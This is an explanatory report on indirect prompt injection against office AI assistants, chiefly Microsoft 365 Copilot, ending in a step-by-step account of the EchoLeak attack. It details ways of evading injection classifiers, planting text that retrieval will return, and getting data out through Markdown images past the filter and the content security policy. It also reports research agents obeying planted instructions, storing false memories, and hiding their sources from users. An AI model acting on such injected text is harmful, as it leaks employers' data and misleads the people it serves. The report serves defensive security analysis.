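# Security risks of workplace AI assistants that read outside content, and why organisations struggle to review them

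## How an AI assistant works inside an office suite

A workplace AI assistant uses a large language model, a system trained to continue text, to answer questions and do tasks over an employee's email, files, chats and calendar. Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of the main products of this kind, works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams (Microsoft's chat and meeting program). Such an assistant reads whatever the employee has received, including text by people outside the organisation, and has the employee's own access rights. An outsider can write instructions into that text, and the model may follow them, which security specialists call indirect prompt injection. Nobody has found a way to rule it out. The reviews that organisations run on software before they build or buy it were designed for programs that keep commands and data separate, which language models do not do.

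Each week, Microsoft 365 gains 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion new files, according to Microsoft's Jared Spataro (2026) in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*. Many organisations have also moved from assistants to agents, which are assistants that can take actions through tools, such as sending mail, editing files or running code. More than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents, according to Microsoft figures in People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its console for keeping track of them.

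### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an employee in a manufacturer's purchasing department is meeting a supplier called Hansen in an hour and types into Copilot, "Summarise what I need to know about the Hansen contract." The signed contract is a PDF on SharePoint, where teams keep shared files. A Word note in the employee's OneDrive, a personal file store, gives the highest price the manufacturer would pay. The employee's mailbox contains a dozen messages from Hansen's sales staff, and colleagues have been complaining in a Teams chat about late deliveries.

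The question goes to an orchestrator, ordinary software that coordinates the steps, before it reaches the language model. In the next step, which Microsoft's architecture documentation calls grounding, Copilot searches the organisation's data for relevant material and adds what it finds to the prompt. It searches through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to everything in the organisation's tenant, which is its separate area within Microsoft's cloud. According to Sanfilippo, in *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture*, Graph covers documents, mail, calendars, Teams conversations and the transcripts of Teams meetings.

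Copilot searches by keyword and by meaning. The keyword search finds passages that contain "Hansen". The search by meaning uses a semantic index, which stores each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. A message about "renewal terms" can therefore turn up even if it never uses the word "contract". In Microsoft's example, a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed". Graph then ranks the results, partly by using what it records about the user and the user's close colleagues.

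The index covers the user's mailbox, Word and PowerPoint files, PDFs, OneNote notebooks and SharePoint pages, plus data from other companies' programs where an administrator has set up a connector. It excludes shared and archived mailboxes. Microsoft's list of contents distinguishes between types of mailbox but not between senders, so a message from Hansen's sales staff appears to be as eligible as one from the employee's manager. Administrators can exclude particular SharePoint sites, but they cannot switch the index off.

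The search usually returns extracts, not whole documents. In a post for outside developers, who can query the same index, Microsoft calls the results "permission-trimmed snippets", meaning that the system has already removed anything the user may not open. Copilot copies these extracts into the model's context, which is all the text the model has available when it writes. This step is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For the Hansen question, the context might be a single run of text containing Microsoft's standing instructions to the model, the employee's question, a clause from the PDF, two paragraphs of a Hansen email and the note about the maximum price. The model itself never opens the mailbox, and its only information about Hansen is what the search has put in the context.

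The model returns its answer to Copilot, which consults Graph and the index again before sending the answer to the app, sometimes with a command for the app to carry out. Microsoft keeps a record of the exchange in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search it.

The answer then arrives as text with markup for headings, links and images, and the app or browser renders it as a formatted page. If the markup includes an image, the browser fetches it from whatever address the markup gives, without anyone clicking. Microsoft explained in a 2025 account of its defences that the address can contain data, so requesting the image can send that data out of the organisation to whoever runs the server. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak of this kind to Microsoft, which then blocked the route.

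Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a lighter product that uses the same orchestrator but searches only the web. To ask it about the contract, the employee has to paste in the text, upload the file, open it in the browser alongside the chat or use a separate agent that has access to company data. An employee who does that has at least chosen the document, whereas in the full product a search engine selects the material, and a stranger's email can enter the context even if the employee has never opened it.

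### Whose access rights the assistant uses

Copilot works with the signed-in user's permissions, so it cannot open a document for an employee who lacks access to it. Ordinary code in the search applies this limit, and nothing the model writes can widen it. Copilot also follows the organisation's sign-in rules, such as multifactor authentication, but these only establish who is asking, not who wrote the passages that the search returns.

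Microsoft presents the inherited permissions as a form of containment, because an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection can reach only the data that the user can reach. This limits the damage, particularly when the user is an intern, but the same permissions make the attack worth trying for an outsider, who starts with no access. Hansen's sales staff, for example, cannot sign in to the manufacturer's tenant. If one of their emails could steer Copilot, they would gain access to everything a purchasing employee can see, including the note about the price. That sometimes includes files that a careless sharing setting has left open to the whole company, a problem that People Matters describes. Microsoft's own account of its defences states that indirect prompt injection relies on the application having the user's level of access.

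### What changes when the assistant can act

The model described so far can do no worse than write a bad answer, though rendering that answer can increase the harm. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, can also take an instruction in plain language, break the task into steps and carry them out across the suite. According to Microsoft's *Application card* for the product, it sends email, schedules meetings, posts in Teams and creates and edits files, and users can set prompts to run on a schedule. Plugins from Microsoft and other companies add more skills. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, it can also complete tasks in the user's own browser, on sites where the user is already signed in, which extends its reach beyond Microsoft 365.

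Like Copilot, Cowork has the user's permissions, but it can use them to write as well as read. If an employee can email the whole department, so can Cowork. Before a sensitive action, Cowork stops and shows a preview, which the user can approve or cancel. The user can also choose "Don't ask again", which skips the prompt for similar actions until the conversation ends. For a scheduled task, Copilot may ask for approvals at setup so that the task can later run unattended. Cowork cannot delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint, and it cannot read encrypted files.

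Recent versions need less prompting. In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a feature for early-access customers that searches a user's email, meetings and chats and suggests the next task to hand over, such as replying to a waiting thread. The user still has to pick the suggestion, but incoming mail now influences what the agent offers to do. Previously, it only supplied material for answering the user's own questions.

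Autopilot, which Microsoft began releasing to some American customers on 17 November 2026, works without waiting for a question. It is an agent that runs continuously in the cloud for days or weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026). It has a memory, tools and its own identity in the organisation's directory. At setup it goes through the past 30 days of mail, meetings, chats and files that its user can access, without sending or changing anything. It then works towards goals the user has set, for example by watching a Teams channel or following up on email threads. Colleagues can call on it in a group chat. The user can require confirmation before important actions, and administrators can restrict its access or cut it off.

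In the Hansen example, the assistant would read a hostile email only when somebody asked about Hansen. An agent that follows up on email threads will read it as part of its routine work.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The term dates from 2022. In a direct injection, the attacker uses the model and types something meant to bypass the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text in something the model will process for someone else.

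In a common example, a recruiter's software gives a model an instruction to score a CV against the job requirements, followed by the CV itself. One candidate has added a line, invisible on the page, instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model also receives the hidden line and may act on it.

An attacker needs no skill to hide the line, and can use white letters on a white background or characters that do not print. The attack does not depend on a special file format. Microsoft notes that a plain text file can carry it, and so can an email, a web page, a shared document or the data that a tool returns. Attackers could also use images, audio and video, which newer models accept. They do not have to hide the instruction, however. If Copilot summarises a mailbox with 200 unread messages, the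 employee may just as easily miss an instruction in plain black type in the middle of the hundredth.

### Why SQL injection could be cured

Security engineers have seen a similar problem with databases, which programs address in a language called SQL. Suppose a website has a box for an order number, and its code builds the database command by adding whatever the visitor types to the end of a fixed command that fetches an order by number. If a visitor types a number followed by more SQL, the database engine runs that SQL too, because it receives a single string and treats all of it as commands. An attacker could use one such box to copy or alter the entire database.

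Parameterised queries prevent this attack. The program sends the engine a command with a blank in it, and the engine works out what the command does. The program sends the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank, when the structure of the command is already fixed. If the visitor has typed SQL, the engine looks for an order with that text as its number and finds none. This works however the attacker words the text, so no filter has to recognise the attack.

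In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C argues that the same cannot be done for a language model. A model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The sequence has no blank for untrusted text, and nothing fixes its structure before that text arrives. Microsoft's instructions, the employee's question and the Hansen email all influence the next token in the same way.

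Developers can mark off the email with special symbols and tell the model to treat the text between them as data. They can also train the model to prioritise its developer's instructions. Both methods help, but the symbols are only more tokens in the sequence, and the priority is a tendency the model learned from examples, whereas the database follows a rule in its code. David C describes such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

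A further difficulty is that, as Microsoft remarks in its account, any text put into a model's input is there to influence the output. An order number has one small job in a query, but a summary of Hansen's email has to depend on the email in ways that nobody can list beforehand. If the email reads "please ignore my previous message, the price is now 12 euros", a good summary should take that into account, yet no general rule about the form of a sentence can distinguish this one from an attack.

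The NCSC post says it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated as SQL injection was, but it does not prove this. The next-token argument shows that nothing in the design of these models guarantees that they will keep instructions separate from data. How often a well-trained model fails to do so has to be measured by experiment. The argument also applies only to the model itself. Ordinary code around the model can still refuse to send a message or fetch an image, and the post treats such controls as the most promising defence.

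### An "inherently confusable" deputy

Prompt injection may fit poorly in the family of code injection, and David C proposes placing it in an older category, the confused deputy. This is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives an office example. An employee asks the company's assistant for permission to view a dashboard, and the developers, to make things easy, have let the assistant use a shared administrator account. A deadline, a persuasive colleague or a document with hidden instructions can then lead the assistant to change permissions, and the log will show only that an administrator account made the change. The article's remedy is to limit the assistant to submitting one request, for one dashboard, which the employee has confirmed.

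An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, because a programmer can make it check whose authority is behind each request. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", because requests from different parties reach it in one stream and it cannot reliably tell whose is whose. It is therefore sensible to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to limit the harm that follows. For an agent, his post recommends considering the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. The danger that remains after every defence is residual risk, which somebody in the organisation has to accept knowingly. If nobody can accept it, the task may be a bad use of a language model.

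The post also describes a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party should have its privileges reduced to those of that party. If this rule were applied strictly to the Hansen question, Copilot would have only the rights of Hansen's sales staff as soon as a Hansen email entered the context. Those staff have no rights in this tenant, so Copilot could no longer put the email next to the contract and the price note. The rule would stop the attack, but it would also stop the summary, because the employee asked Copilot to combine a stranger's text with private files. Reducing privileges works well for a request to see one dashboard, but much less well for an assistant whose selling point is its ability to search everywhere.

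### Vendor, customer and outsider

Responsibility for all this is divided. Microsoft, the vendor, writes the orchestrator and the standing instructions, decides what the app will render and which actions need approval, and fixes flaws when someone finds them. Cowork uses models from Anthropic, which acts as Microsoft's subcontractor, for most of its reasoning.

The customer organisation decides who may open which files, which employees get an agent, and which plugins and connectors it allows, but it cannot inspect the model or rewrite the orchestrator. Its employees approve the agent's actions. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, a help page for both personal and work accounts, warns that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions" and tells users that they are responsible for the actions it takes on their behalf. That is a lot to ask of users who see only a preview of the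 finished email and not the passage that prompted it.

The outsider is anyone whose text can reach the assistant's context, such as a supplier, a job applicant, the owner of a web page or a stranger with a list of email addresses. They don't need an account in the organisation's tenant or a stolen password. In the Hansen case, knowing the employee's email address is enough to get a message into the mailbox that Copilot searches.

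## What outsiders can reach through an assistant

Email is the simplest way for an outsider to put text where an assistant will find it. The table lists others, along with the data an assistant can open for its user and the channels through which that data could leave. The rows are independent, so an attacker can combine any way in with any way out.

| Ways in | What the assistant can reach | Ways out |
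| --- | --- | --- |
| Emails | The user's mailbox | Images that load by themselves |
| Shared documents | The user's own files | Links that the user clicks |
| Calendar invitations | Team sites and shared folders | Files saved where the outsider can open them |
| Web pages | Chats and meeting transcripts | Calls to connected tools |
| Meeting transcripts | The user's calendar | Emails and chat messages |
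| Connected programs from other companies | Files that a colleague has shared too widely | Code that the agent runs |
| Links that pre-fill a prompt | The assistant's memory of the user | Signals hidden in ordinary actions |

### How outside text gets in

Calendar invitations and meeting transcripts are easy to overlook. The sender of an invitation writes its description, and a supplier who joins a Teams call adds to the transcript by speaking. Copilot's search covers calendars and transcripts, so an outsider should be able to reach the assistant through either. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) lists transcripts beside emails and shared documents as content that an attacker might control.

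Some organisations let their agents open only approved websites. This blocks pages that the attacker has built, but *IPI-proxy* (2026) points out that an attacker can still reach the agent through any wiki page, comment field or third-party widget they can write to on an approved site. Connectors have the same weakness. A connected sales database, for example, may include whatever a stranger types into the contact form on the company's website.

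An outsider can put a prompt into a user's assistant with a link that the user clicks once. Most major assistants accept a web address containing a question, and the link opens the assistant with that question already entered. Microsoft (2026) reviewed such links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a favourable remark about the company in the assistant's memory. Many of the links were behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which anyone can make with downloadable tools. The companies were all real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft gives no success rate, and says that several of these tricks no longer work in Copilot. A defence that treats emails and web pages as suspect may still miss these prompts, because they appear in the box where the user types.

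In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) compared several routes in a live test. They installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that takes requests through chat apps, on a real server with test accounts for email, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. They then tested it against 169 attacks, with goals such as leaking protected information, changing a security setting or transferring cryptocurrency. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on which of five models ran the agent.

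The 15 attacks sent through group chats worked against every model, with the agent acting on instructions from people whose identity nobody had verified. Subtracting these from the totals shows that about 3 of the other 154 attacks succeeded against the most resistant model, and about 35 against the least resistant. For the more resistant models, the way the software handled group messages therefore mattered far more than the wording of the emails and documents. OpenClaw is not an office suite, however, and a Teams channel with guests may behave differently.

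### What lies within reach

The middle column is effectively the user's own access rights. A thief with the employee's password would have the same rights but would have to work out what was worth taking. An attacker who injects an instruction can leave that work to the assistant. Hansen's sales staff do not know that the note about the maximum price exists or what it is called, but Copilot searches by meaning, so a description of the note would probably find it.

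What an attacker can reach depends largely on how often the assistant searches. If it searches once, before the model writes anything, the attacker can reach only the passages retrieved for the employee's question. An agent that can run further searches can look for the note, whatever the employee asked.

### How data gets out

Besides images, the answer can carry data out in a link, if the user follows it. If the assistant has tools, an injection may be able to send data out without using the answer. Microsoft gives the example of an application that can write to public code repositories. An agent could also save a copy of a file in a folder that the supplier can open, and an agent that runs code could connect to the attacker's server, unless its environment blocks the traffic.

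Microsoft also describes covert channels, in which the attacker learns something by watching whether the agent has used a tool. Each observation gives one yes-or-no answer, and ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. If Hansen's staff already knew that the manufacturer's maximum price lay between 5 and 15 euros, ten meeting invitations that the agent either accepted or declined could give them the figure to the cent.

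### The lethal trifecta

Together, the three columns match the "lethal trifecta" that the developer Willison (2025) describes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal the private data from a system that combines all three, and that removing any one of them stops the theft, even if the model still follows the attacker's instructions.

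Vendors' repairs support this. Willison lists 17 cases between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. One case was EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Willison (2025) notes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that it combined all three elements in a single product. Customers can also create a vulnerability that no vendor made. An employee who connects one company's mail tool to another's file tool may complete the trifecta without either company knowing.

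The argument assumes that a determined attacker will always get some instruction past the model. Anthropic disputes this for its coding agent, Claude Code. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts against three Claude models in "auto mode", in which software approves the agent's actions instead of the user. None succeeded. Willison (2026) would like independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package if installing it looks like a normal step in a project.

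Zero out of 720 is a strong result for the kind of attacks Trajectory Labs tried. But the 720 attempts came from 72 scenarios, so they were not all independent trials, and they tested an assistant working on a coding project rather than a mailbox. For an office assistant, it still seems wise to check how many of the three elements are present and whether one can be removed.

### Harm without a way out

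The trifecta covers only data theft. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts outgoing network requests, but OpenAI warns on the setting's help page that an injection in a web page or an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of a response.

An attacker can mislead a user if the assistant reads untrusted text and the user believes its answer. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to summarise a $500 invoice in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to report the total as $50. The assistant takes no extra action, such as opening another file or sending data, so a control that looks for unusual actions would not detect the attack.

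A similar attack alters payment details. If the user has asked an agent to pay an invoice, everyone expects a payment, so the attacker only has to change the account number. Chang and colleagues point out that checking which tools the agent uses, and in what order, cannot catch this because both are correct.

In another kind of attack, the agent sends phishing links to the user's colleagues. Microsoft notes that these messages pass the standard checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. The attacker needs no secret, only an agent that has read the attacker's text and can send mail inside the company. Two of the goals in the OpenClaw test, changing security settings and transferring cryptocurrency, also did not depend on sending out private data.

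Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the trifecta to cover such cases. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. "Change state" covers edits, payments and deletions as well as messages.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the addition but objected that untrustworthy input and the power to change things can together do harm even when no private data is involved. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any system that matters counts as sensitive access, so an agent without sensitive access could change only unimportant things. This answers the objection, but it also means that almost any useful office agent that reads incoming mail will have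 all three properties, since even a shared calendar or a list of suppliers' bank accounts matters. The rule then amounts to having a person approve what the agent does.

Meta also says that its rule does not protect against misinformation in the agent's response, which it groups with the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection. That grouping may suit a travel assistant, but a purchasing department could easily lose more money from a wrong bank account number in a summary than from a leaked price note.

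### Instructions that wait

The injections described so far take effect as soon as the model reads them, but an injection can also be written to act later. Chang and colleagues, whose team includes members of Microsoft's Security Response Center, classify injections by nine two-way distinctions. Four concern the text and how it arrives: whether the system treats its source as trusted, whether it comes in one piece or several, whether the user can see it, and whether a person who saw it could understand it. Three compare it with the user's request: whether it keeps to the same subject, whether it changes the agent's actions or only their content, and whether it lets the agent finish the original task. The last two are whether it waits for a condition and whether it tries to change something the agent keeps for later.

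The classification depends on the user's request and the system's rules as well as the attacker's words. If a document says to send the completed report to a certain address, an assistant should ignore this when the user wants a summary, but follow it when the user has asked it to carry out the document's instructions.

A conditional injection might tell the assistant to send the invoice to the attacker only if the user asks to pay it. If the user asks for a summary instead, the assistant behaves normally. The condition also defeats some detectors, which give the model the suspect text with a dummy task and check whether it still produces the known answer. If the dummy task is not a payment, the model answers correctly and the detector misses the injection.

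Chang and colleagues tried this on 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated attacks on agents. The model GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 original attacks. The team then had another model rewrite them so that each waited for a condition, kept to the subject of the user's task and altered only the content of an expected action. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. The sample is small, and the team chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it had resisted all the originals, so the gap may be narrower for other models. Even so, resisting the original attacks did not mean the model would resist the quieter ones.

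Memory can extend the delay between an injection and its effect from minutes to months. Microsoft 365 Copilot can save facts and instructions about a user and apply them in later conversations. If an injection gets a rule saved to memory, deleting the original email does not remove it. The saved rule can also lose the record of where it came from, so a system that distrusts outside email may later treat it as the user's own preference. In one published attack, a document about Albert Einstein contained a malicious instruction that Copilot saved to memory only after the user answered a question about whether the summary was helpful.

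Researchers have only recently begun to measure well what outsiders can reach through an assistant. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that span several sessions. Two substantial experiments followed the next month.

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, built a simulated email assistant with a memory and sent it a single hostile email. The assistant read the email, stored the instruction in it and carried on as normal. The instruction was to forward the user's message to the attacker when the user later mentioned a sensitive matter, such as tax or health. In the worst cases, this worked in 85% of trials with GPT-5-mini and 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 100 harmless sessions in between. The researchers assumed that the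 attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions and memory design, and a search program refined each email over as many as 40 rounds. The assistant could send mail without asking for approval. With some kinds of memory, the user could not look up what the assistant had stored.

Pulipaka and colleagues instead planted false facts about the user, hidden in documents such as news articles, legal filings and patents. With GPT-5.5, one reusable piece of text got its false memory saved in up to 99.8% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to fool, and the attack succeeded in 15 of the 200 cases that aimed at the agent's actions. Many assistants look up memories by similarity of meaning, so the attacker could also reword the false memory to resemble questions the user was likely to ask. When the team followed the attack from the document to a later conversation, the assistant behaved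 as the attacker wanted in 41% to 74% of the conversational tests, depending on the model.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also found an average attack success rate of about 50% across two agents, with a higher rate where the agent read and wrote its memory more freely. Results vary too much between models and designs for a single figure to describe the risk. The findings do suggest that limits on what an assistant may save, and when, need as much care as limits on what it may send.

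### One hostile email, with and without an assistant

Suppose a criminal has taken over a salesperson's account at Hansen and emails the manufacturer's purchasing employee about renewal terms. The email also contains two instructions, in white letters under the ordinary text, for any assistant that processes it. One is to find the highest price the manufacturer would pay and send it back. The other is to treat a new bank account as the agreed one for future payments.

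Without an assistant, the white text does nothing, because the employee cannot see it and no other program acts on it. The criminal could put the bank details in plain view and try to persuade the employee, but that is ordinary fraud and was possible before. File permissions stop the criminal from opening the price note. If the finance department phones every supplier on a known number before changing a bank account, the call will reveal that the new account is fraudulent. Checks for forged senders will not catch the message, because it comes from a real Hansen account.

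Suppose the employee now has an assistant that can summarise but has no tools. Before a meeting, the employee asks it what Hansen wants, and the search returns the email and the price note together. The criminal now has some influence over the answer, which may present the new bank account as settled or omit the complaints about late deliveries. The employee may also trust a bank account in the summary more than one in an unexpected email.

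The assistant's context now contains both the price note and an instruction to send it to Hansen. The note can leak through the answer only if the app loads images and links from unknown addresses. Permissions still limit what the search can return. The finance department's phone call still works, as long as staff make it even when the request comes from a colleague, who by now may sincerely believe that the account has changed.

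A criminal can do much more with an agent that can send mail. It could reply to Hansen with the price, and it could write to the finance department from the employee's account, asking them to enter the new bank details in the system. That second message is internal, so it passes every check on its sender. Blocking images hardly matters any more, because the mail tool is a better way to send data out.

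The remaining control is approval. An employee who reads Cowork's preview carefully would see the maximum price in a message to the supplier. They would not see it if they had chosen "Don't ask again" or approved a scheduled task in advance.

Meta suggests letting an email agent either read mail only from trusted senders or write only to trusted recipients. Neither option helps much here, because Hansen is a supplier the employee writes to all the time and would be on both lists. File permissions still apply, but the limit they set is now everything the employee can open. The phone call to Hansen still protects the payment, but not the price.

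If the agent has a memory, the email may need to work only once. A saved rule to copy the salesperson in on anything about Hansen's prices would remain after the employee deleted the email. The employee would find the rule only by going through the saved memories and recognising that it came from someone else.

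## EchoLeak: how one email could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed only an email from any address, whereas the criminal in the Hansen example first had to take over a supplier's account. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything, and Copilot did not need to be able to send email. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, named the attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, catalogued it as CVE-2025-32711 and had fixed it on its own servers by the time Aim published its findings in June.

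The main account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), comes from the people who found the vulnerability and describes each step of the attack. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed the attack from published material in *EchoLeak*, a peer-reviewed case study, and did not try to reproduce it.

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real organisation. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft said it had dealt with the problem before customers were affected, though its statement did not explain how it had checked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls EchoLeak a controlled research chain. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) describes it as an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration", which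 is wrong on the evidence from both Microsoft and Aim.

### An email that seemed to address the employee

Microsoft checks incoming text with XPIA classifiers, models trained to recognise prompt injections and meant to stop them before they reach the language model. XPIA stands for cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. The classifiers work only if an attack reads differently from ordinary mail. Aim's email didn't, because the researchers phrased its instructions as requests to the employee and never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI.

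Reddy and Gujral expect the classifier would have caught a blunt order to Copilot to ignore its previous instructions. A request to gather some project files for a compliance check is harder to catch, because managers send such requests every day. Ravia blames a shortage of good training examples, since an injection can be about any subject and in any tone or language. More examples would probably help, but a classifier cannot always distinguish an attack from an ordinary request by its wording alone.

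According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the same research group, now part of Cato Networks, found in late 2026 that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but still followed one disguised as a routine business requirement.

### Writing an email that many questions would retrieve

An email that passes the classifier has no effect until it enters the model's context. In Ravia's account, that happens only when the employee asks Copilot a question and the search selects the hostile email as relevant. So "zero-click" means that the employee does nothing unusual, and an employee who never used Copilot would have been safe. Goldman's article instead describes Copilot scanning mail in the background.

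The attacker does not know what the employee will ask. A search by meaning uses an embedding model to compute vectors for the question and the stored passages, then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A short email has a single vector, so only questions on its own subject will retrieve it. An attacker could study the target and guess the likely questions, but Ravia says this gives a poor retrieval rate.

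Ravia's alternative is "RAG spraying", which means covering as many subjects as possible. The attacker can send many emails or, as Aim chose to do, send one long email that the system splits into chunks, each with its own vector.

The researchers first considered filling it with altered copies of the same instructions. They suspected that after adding random characters to a text, or swapping letters for similar-looking symbols, a language model would still understand it but an embedding model would place it somewhere else. When they tested this on OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002, the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7.

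On this model's scale, 0.7 is about what one would expect from unrelated texts. The model gave a higher score to the unrelated phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". The 0.7 was also the lowest score, not an average. The test shows that an altered copy can be far from the original, but not that a set of copies would be near the questions employees ask.

Aim could not use the method against Copilot because it did not know which embedding model Copilot used, or even whether retrieval relied mainly on vectors. Instead, the researchers divided the email into sections and gave each a heading that presented it as a complete guide to a common office subject, such as onboarding, leave of absence or HR questions. They repeated the same instructions under each heading, so a question about any of these subjects could retrieve the email. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved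 it for various topics, but gives no success rate.

Getting an assistant to retrieve planted text is a real obstacle for attackers. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately on 11 standard document collections. Without preparation, planted instructions never came up in response to natural questions, and copying the user's question into the planted text helped only a little. When the team computed a few opening words tailored to one question, the text came up almost every time with all eight embedding models tested, for as little as 21 US cents per question.

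Aim's headings resemble the copying method more than the tailored one, so they might do badly in a large archive. But at least one of the test collections has more than eight million documents, while an employee's mailbox may contain only a few passages about parental leave. The tailored method also requires the attacker to query the target's embedding model, which Aim could not do for Copilot.

### From Copilot's answer to the attacker's server

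Once in the context, the email instructed Copilot to take the most sensitive item there and put it in a web address. The researchers did not need to know what that item was. It could come from the earlier conversation, files and messages Copilot had retrieved, or details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation.

Ravia does not describe Copilot running further searches on the attacker's instructions, so a single question would expose much less than everything the employee can open. The headings probably also affected what could leak, since a section on parental leave would mostly come up alongside personnel documents. Hansen's price note would leak only if the employee had asked about Hansen earlier in the same chat, or if the attacker had included a heading on supplier contracts.

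The attacker then had to get the data out. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a way of formatting plain text with ordinary characters. A Markdown link usually has the visible words in square brackets, followed immediately by the address in round brackets. Copilot removed links written this way if they led outside the organisation, so the employee could not click them.

Markdown also has a less common notation for links, in which a label follows the visible words and the address appears beside the same label on a separate line, like a footnote. Copilot's filter did not cover this notation, so the app rendered a working link to the attacker's server with the stolen data inside the address. Willison thinks Microsoft forgot about this notation.

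At this stage the attack still needed a click, as did an earlier attack on Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier one, in which an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link as invisible characters. Researchers found that flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July.

Aim used an image so that the attack didn't need a click. A Markdown image is written like a link with an exclamation mark in front, and the filter had the same gap for images. Browsers fetch images automatically, so the stolen data would be sent as soon as the answer appeared.

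Copilot's page had another safeguard against this, a content security policy, in which a website gives the browser a list of the servers it may load images and other material from. The browser refuses to load anything from elsewhere, whatever the page contains. Copilot's list for images had 29 different entries, almost all for Microsoft services, and 11 of these covered every subdomain of the site they named.

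The list protects data only if the permitted servers do not pass requests on to others. Aim first found a SharePoint service that would fetch any address, but the attack worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The researchers then found a Teams service that did the same without an invitation. They had Copilot write an image address that pointed to this service and included the attacker's address, with the stolen data inside it. Teams was on the list, so the browser sent the request, and the Teams server then contacted the attacker's server.

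Willison calls this an open redirect, a server that sends the browser to another address. In Ravia's account, however, the browser would not have followed a redirect here, and the attack depended on the server making the request, which security engineers call server-side request forgery. The technique remained useful to attackers. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) used it in another attack on Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim's former team reported in December 2026 that data had leaked through Bing, which was already on the 2025 list.

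Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that Microsoft's defences failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big". Unpredictability explains why the classifier and the model failed, but the link filter and the image list are ordinary code that behaves the same way every time. Microsoft calls such defences deterministic, meaning they can guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The guarantee covers only the cases the programmers thought of, and here they had missed a notation and a server. Once found, gaps like these can be closed permanently.

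Copilot usually names the sources of an answer, so an employee who asked about parental leave might have noticed that a stranger's email was among them. Aim wrote in the email that its "recipient" must never refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. This safeguard relied on the model to report its sources, whatever instructions they contained. Reddy and Gujral think the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image or link.

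### Does "LLM scope violation" describe anything new?

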